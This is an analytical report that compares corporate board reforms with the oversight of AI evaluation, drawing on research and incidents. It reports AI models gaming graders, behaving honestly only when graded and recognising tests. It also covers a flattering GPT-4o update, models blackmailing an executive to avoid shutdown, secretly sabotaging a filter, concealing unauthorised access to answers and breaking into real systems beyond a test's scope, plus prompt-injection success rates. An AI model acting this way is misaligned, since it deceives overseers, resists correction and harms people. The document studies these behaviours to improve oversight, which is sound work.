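Using a system as the judge in its own evaluation could protect it from replacement, even though staff make that choice. Suppose a company compares its current system with an equally good rival on 1,000 tasks and uses the current system as the judge. An unbiased judge would give each about 500 wins. With a 28-point bias toward itself, the current system would win 640 to 360, and managers would probably keep it. The company can correct this by changing the judge, which is much easier than replacing a friendly board, but somebody has to notice the bias first.

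Simple precautions also reduced models' bias against human writing, by 17% to 63%. Xu and colleagues either told models to ignore where a résumé came from or combined their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

### Learning what graders reward

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can be wrong, the model may learn to produce work that looks good but isn't.

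In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of, its answers convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming tasks. Nobody had set out to train a misleading model, so this was a by-product of rewarding approval.

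More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act to satisfy the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary tests because, if the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that acts only to get a good grade will both tell the truth.

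Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers used training rather than stating the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

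They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the 87% condition, the later version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents. It became honest mainly when it believed the grader preferred honesty. A second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training that taught the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

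These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product people used. The trend was also stronger on some coding and honesty tasks than on others. The method can't establish whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, so the result does not show that o3 wanted to keep its position.

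Relying on repeated tests is harder to justify because a model that is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty could pass all of them. A chief executive who learns which targets the pay committee watches poses a similar problem, although directors can at least see the company's results afterwards.

During the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model increasingly speculated in its written reasoning about how a grader would assess its work, sometimes when nothing indicated that it was being graded. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training. An analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it also reasoned this way without writing it down in a small but non-negligible share of training episodes. The trend had not led to more bad behaviour, and Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models.

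Opus 4.8 could also tell most tests from real use. When Anthropic asked it to compare transcripts, it very consistently rated real work inside the company as more realistic than evaluations, except for one narrow group of tests. A model that can tell the difference will not necessarily exploit it. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its behaviour changed only moderately.

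### Winning users' approval

Users also evaluate AI systems, by rating answers and by deciding whether to keep paying. Anthropic studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for potentially "disempowering" exchanges, which might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt values that were not really theirs, or act in ways they would regret. Only about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions.

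Anthropic then examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated exchanges with moderate or severe potential for harm more positively than usual. When they seemed to have acted on the advice, for instance by sending their partner a message Claude had drafted, ratings were below the usual level. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

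Because of this exception, delayed feedback will not always correct a mistaken first impression. A user who regrets a message knows something went wrong, but one who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may feel grateful for it. Shareholders can make the same mistake about an executive who persuades them that a failing strategy is working.

Users chose whether to give ratings, so the ratings probably include too many very good and very bad experiences. A Claude model, Claude Opus 4.5, also classified the conversations with Claude, although Anthropic checked its judgements against human ones. Users mostly asked Claude what to do or asked it to write something for them, and it complied. It didn't usually push them in a particular direction.

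In April 2025, approval of this kind contributed to OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's own review, the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which weakened the signals that had held flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it.

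The update's flattery was a by-product of training, and it helped the update pass a test based partly on whether people liked it. OpenAI's managers then trusted that test over the testers' doubts. The update therefore had some influence, but only over its own release and only for a few days.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. The next day Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

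Altman's return in November 2023 had been similar, in that people with no formal say in his removal got it reversed within days. OpenAI had considered the new model's better test results but had underestimated the downsides of replacing the old one, which included the distress and possible departure of people attached to it. Unlike a company with two candidates for chief executive, though, OpenAI could keep both models. GPT-4o returned as an option for subscribers rather than as the main model, and its supporters delayed its retirement by about six months.

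It is debatable whether GPT-4o gained leverage at all. Pleasing users is part of a chatbot's job, so a model that people miss may have done that job well. If people missed it because it agreed with them too readily, their loyalty is weaker evidence of its quality. Each explanation probably applied to some users. In either case, users organised the protest and OpenAI's managers made the decision.

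Attachment this strong seems unusual. In Anthropic's study, about 1 conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment to Claude, such as treating it as a romantic partner, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence. But a tiny share of a very large user base can still be many people, and they may be much more vocal than users who don't mind a change.

How hard it is for an organization to replace a model depends on what it has built around it. Opus 4.6 helped repair its own tests, but Anthropic still superseded it with two newer Opus models in less than four months. Frequent upgrades suggest that moving to a new model from the same vendor is fairly easy, but they are a poor guide to how hard it is to change vendors, because an upgrade usually works with the same software and contract.

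Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's tests of ability, but it was less successful in a simulated business because it fell for more scams and negotiated less well. Anthropic attributed the change to removing some training that had made Opus 4.7 better at business but also less honest.

Anthropic also tested how well the models resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The figures below are success rates for a single attack, with the models reasoning before they acted and Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

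| Type of work | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Using a web browser | 4.2% | 0.5% |

A company that uses the model to operate computers might reasonably delay this upgrade, while one that uses it to browse the web should welcome it. The successor's weaknesses make the older model harder to replace, but they do not show that the older model made itself hard to replace, as an executive does by keeping important knowledge private.

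### Deliberate attempts to avoid replacement

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) describes experiments by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere that tested whether models would act against a company to prevent their own replacement. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email and could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Models from several other developers behaved similarly.

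This is direct evidence that some models will try to change a decision about their own future without anyone telling them to. But the researchers wrote the scenario to give the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and it involved no real person or decision. They also knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models tested are now old, and later ones may behave better or recognise a test more quickly.

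Anthropic's more recent experiments tested for less obvious forms of interference. In one, researchers asked models to write an internal company filter, in a scenario designed so that the models would dislike the filter's purpose. In 0.8% of attempts, Opus 4.1 secretly wrote a filter that would not work properly, while Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 a set of 9,000 past requests from its own staff and found no sabotage. It cautioned that the filter scenario was contrived and that models may behave differently if they suspect a test.

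Højmark and colleagues cite an incident involving a real measurement, taken from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then tried to avoid arousing suspicion. In its written reasoning, it referred to what someone might notice if they checked, so this was more than an accident of training. However, the model was trying to get a good score on one task, and nothing in the account suggests it was trying to avoid being replaced.

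None of these experiments or incidents shows an AI system deliberately changing a real decision about whether to keep it. GPT-4o's return comes closest, but it did not depend on any plan by the model. A successful deliberate attempt would be harder to find than a failed one, because managers who kept a system because of a distorted test would see only a good result.

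## Which board reforms would protect the evaluators of AI systems?

Stock exchanges and lawmakers have worked for decades to keep executives from taking part in their own evaluation. Anthropic faced the same problem with an AI system when it let Opus 4.6 help repair the tests that measured it. Britain and the United States both changed who sits on company boards, and researchers have measured how executive dismissals changed afterwards.

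### Dismissals after the British and American reforms

In December 1992, after the collapse of several British companies, each dominated by a single executive, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury recommended that every listed company have at least three outside directors and that different people serve as chief executive and chairman. Companies could ignore this advice, but from June 1993 the London Stock Exchange required them to say whether they followed it and, if not, why.

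Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002), in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover*, followed 460 industrial companies from 1989 to 1996. During that period 288 adopted both recommendations, while 150 complied throughout and 22 never did. At the adopters, the share of outside directors on the board rose from 26% to 47%, mostly because companies added seats, and the share of chief executives forced out each year rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

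The table shows forced departures a year, with companies ranked by their profitability over three years relative to their industry.

| Profitability | Adopters, before | Adopters, after | Always complied, 1989–1992 | Always complied, 1993–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 5.5% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Second-lowest | 2.3% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Second-highest | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
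| Highest quarter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before adopting the code, these companies removed the worst performers about half as often as companies that already complied. Afterwards, they did so at a similar rate, and the most profitable companies still removed nobody. The increase seems to come from the outside directors, although that result is only weakly significant. Separating the roles of chair and chief executive made no detectable difference.

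Dahya and colleagues found little sign that the dismissals came from struggling companies that had adopted the code to placate shareholders. The adopters had not been doing badly beforehand, and the forced departures were spread over the three years after adoption instead of coming at about the same time. More dismissals help only if the successors are better, and Dahya and McConnell (2003), in *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation*, found that companies that added directors to comply improved their operating performance.

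British companies could still choose whether and when to comply, but the American listing rules that followed the 2002 reforms were compulsory. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) used those rules to study 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. In 2001, 25% of them lacked an independent majority on the board and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. Like Coles and colleagues, Guo and Masulis used companies that already met each rule as a comparison group, to account for the other reforms of the time.

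At companies without an independent majority on the board, a fall from beating the market by 23 percentage points to trailing it by 20 raised the chance of the chief executive's dismissal by 1.5 points before the new rule. Requiring an independent majority added another 2.4 points. At companies without an independent nominating committee, the same fall raised the chance by 1.7 points, and requiring one added 2 points. An independent nominating committee strengthened the link between poor performance and dismissal even where most of the board was already independent, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Making the audit and pay committees independent had no clear effect on dismissals.

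Critics of such rules object that tests of formal independence are easy to satisfy, because a chief executive can usually find a sympathetic person who passes them all. Coles and colleagues' work on directors who joined after the chief executive supports this objection. Using the same rule change, they found that having more such directors weakened the link between poor returns and dismissal. The two studies classify dismissals differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Both could also be right if the rules made boards tougher on average but the new directors were more lenient than those who had joined before the chief executive. Guo and Masulis conclude that the rules did constrain who joined the board. Even with the rule's effect added, though, a very bad year raised the chance of dismissal by only about 4 percentage points.

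### Choosing evaluators without the evaluated party

The American results suggest that reforms should focus most on who selects the evaluators. For an AI system, the equivalent of an independent nominating committee is a group that chooses the tests, graders and reviewers without suggestions from the system, its vendor or the manager who sponsored it.

It may be harder to keep the vendor and the sponsor out of choosing evaluators and tests than to keep the system out. A model has no formal say in who evaluates it, but a developer's staff may choose the tests for a product whose release they are counting on. The organization could record who proposed each test and grader, much as American companies must report who recommended each new director, but the record would have to be far more complete than those companies' disclosures to be useful.

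An AI system cannot have influenced tests that people wrote before it existed, so those tests are a little like directors who joined the board before the chief executive did. But old tests become too easy, and their answers can leak into later models' training data. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing new ones, often under time pressure and with a capable model available to help.

### Deliberating without the system's help

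Directors who meet regularly without management can speak freely about the chief executive. People who review an AI system could likewise analyse the results and write down their conclusions before asking the system for any help or comment. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Such a review could catch mistakes if people have already reached their own conclusions, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

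The difficulty is the amount of material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer, and those contained a fourth.

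Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading those at two minutes each would have taken about 150 people a year. People could instead check a random sample of Claude's decisions. If they found no mistakes in 3,000 decisions, the true error rate would probably be below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 9.2 million is 9,200 transcripts, and Anthropic was looking for a handful of serious cases. Sampling can therefore show that a model is a generally reliable reviewer, but it cannot rule out that the model missed something important.

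### Graders from a different model family

Stock exchanges do not count a director as independent if a close relative is one of the company's executives. The AI counterpart is to have another developer's model grade the system, which should reduce models' bias toward their own work.

Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and with similar methods. If two graders each miss 10% of faulty answers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faulty answers will get past both. But if 5% of faulty answers would fool any current model, and the graders' remaining mistakes are unrelated, about 5.3% will get past both. Each grader still misses 10%, but the second catches far fewer of the first one's mistakes than the evaluators expect.

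An organization can measure this overlap by planting answers with known faults and counting how often both graders miss the same fault. People would need to write some of the faults, since a model may not think of the ones that models overlook. Using another developer's model also means showing confidential work to a possible competitor.

### Keeping a tested substitute ready

A careful board prepares for its chief executive's departure by training deputies and tracking outside candidates. OpenAI's directors had not prepared enough when they dismissed Sam Altman. An organization that depends on an AI system could give part of its real work to a rival system every month to learn what switching would involve.

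In an earlier example, a company kept the worse of two systems because the better one was worth $6 million more but switching to it would cost $9 million. If regular practice cut the switching cost to $2 million, the company would gain $4 million by switching. If the substitute costs $1 million a year to maintain, it pays for itself when the chance of such an opportunity in a given year is above 25%. The substitute is worth more if the company may also have to shut down the current system in an emergency.

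The main difficulty is finding a substitute that does not depend on whatever has gone wrong. A newer model from the same vendor may share the fault. A rival's model solves that problem but needs access to the company's systems and data, which creates another security risk. Neither model helps if the company has to stop using AI for the task, so some staff also need to keep practising the work.

### Outside auditors in practice

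Public companies hire outside accountants to check their books, and American law requires the directors who oversee the audit to be independent. Outside review of AI developers is far newer, and much of it so far has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that methods like those it used would detect a higher risk.

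The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way of knowing that their trust was misplaced.

Under the terms of their review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the report, and Anthropic could block the review or remove parts of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks before publication.

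Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

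In November, METR published two reviews based on far more access than it had for its October review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

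On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, a deadline also reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord that the companies signed in September (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so they may choose their auditors before settling the standards that the auditors could hold them to.

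### Who selects, pays and informs the reviewers

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but it acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund such work. Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, will evaluate Anthropic's models. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. With that much money committed, Accenture has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

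In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

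The point about authority seems stronger than the one about friendship. Social ties between directors and chief executives do appear to weaken oversight, but METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) did not think the company's February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In both autumn reviews, however, METR agreed that the risk was low. These reviews do not show what would happen if a reviewer concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model. Research on pay consultants also suggests that an adviser's other contracts matter less than who can dismiss the adviser, and here the company under review can dismiss its reviewer.

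A reviewer with several clients depends less on each of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Fixed terms that a company could not cut short would also make reviewers less dependent, as would paying them from a common fund.

A government body avoids some of these problems. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own report on tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. The institute did not need Anthropic to hire it, and it published findings that embarrassed Anthropic and also itself, because it had deliberately left internet access on. But unless the law requires developers to cooperate,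 even a government tester needs their permission to examine an unreleased model.

### What distance costs

Independent evaluators usually know less about what they are judging. Outside directors see less of the company and find it harder to check what they hear, which is why some economists think shareholders can gain from a friendly board. An AI developer decides which records to share, so it is the party most likely to withhold information from a tough reviewer.

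Whether closeness is worth the risk depends on two things:

chance that the public learns of a fault = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it

Suppose an embedded team would find 80% of serious faults and report 70% of those, while a distant team would find 40% and report 95%. The public would learn of 56% of the faults from the embedded team and 38% from the distant one. But if friendship or fear of losing access cut the embedded team's reporting rate to 40%, that 56% would fall to 32%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI evaluators, and doing so would be hard because outsiders can't distinguish a fault that a reviewer kept quiet about from one that nobody found.

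An organization could have embedded staff collect the evidence and people with no ties to the developer judge it and decide what to publish. These outside judges could ask for particular records and speak to employees directly, but they would still depend on the embedded staff to tell them what to ask for, much as directors depend on management.
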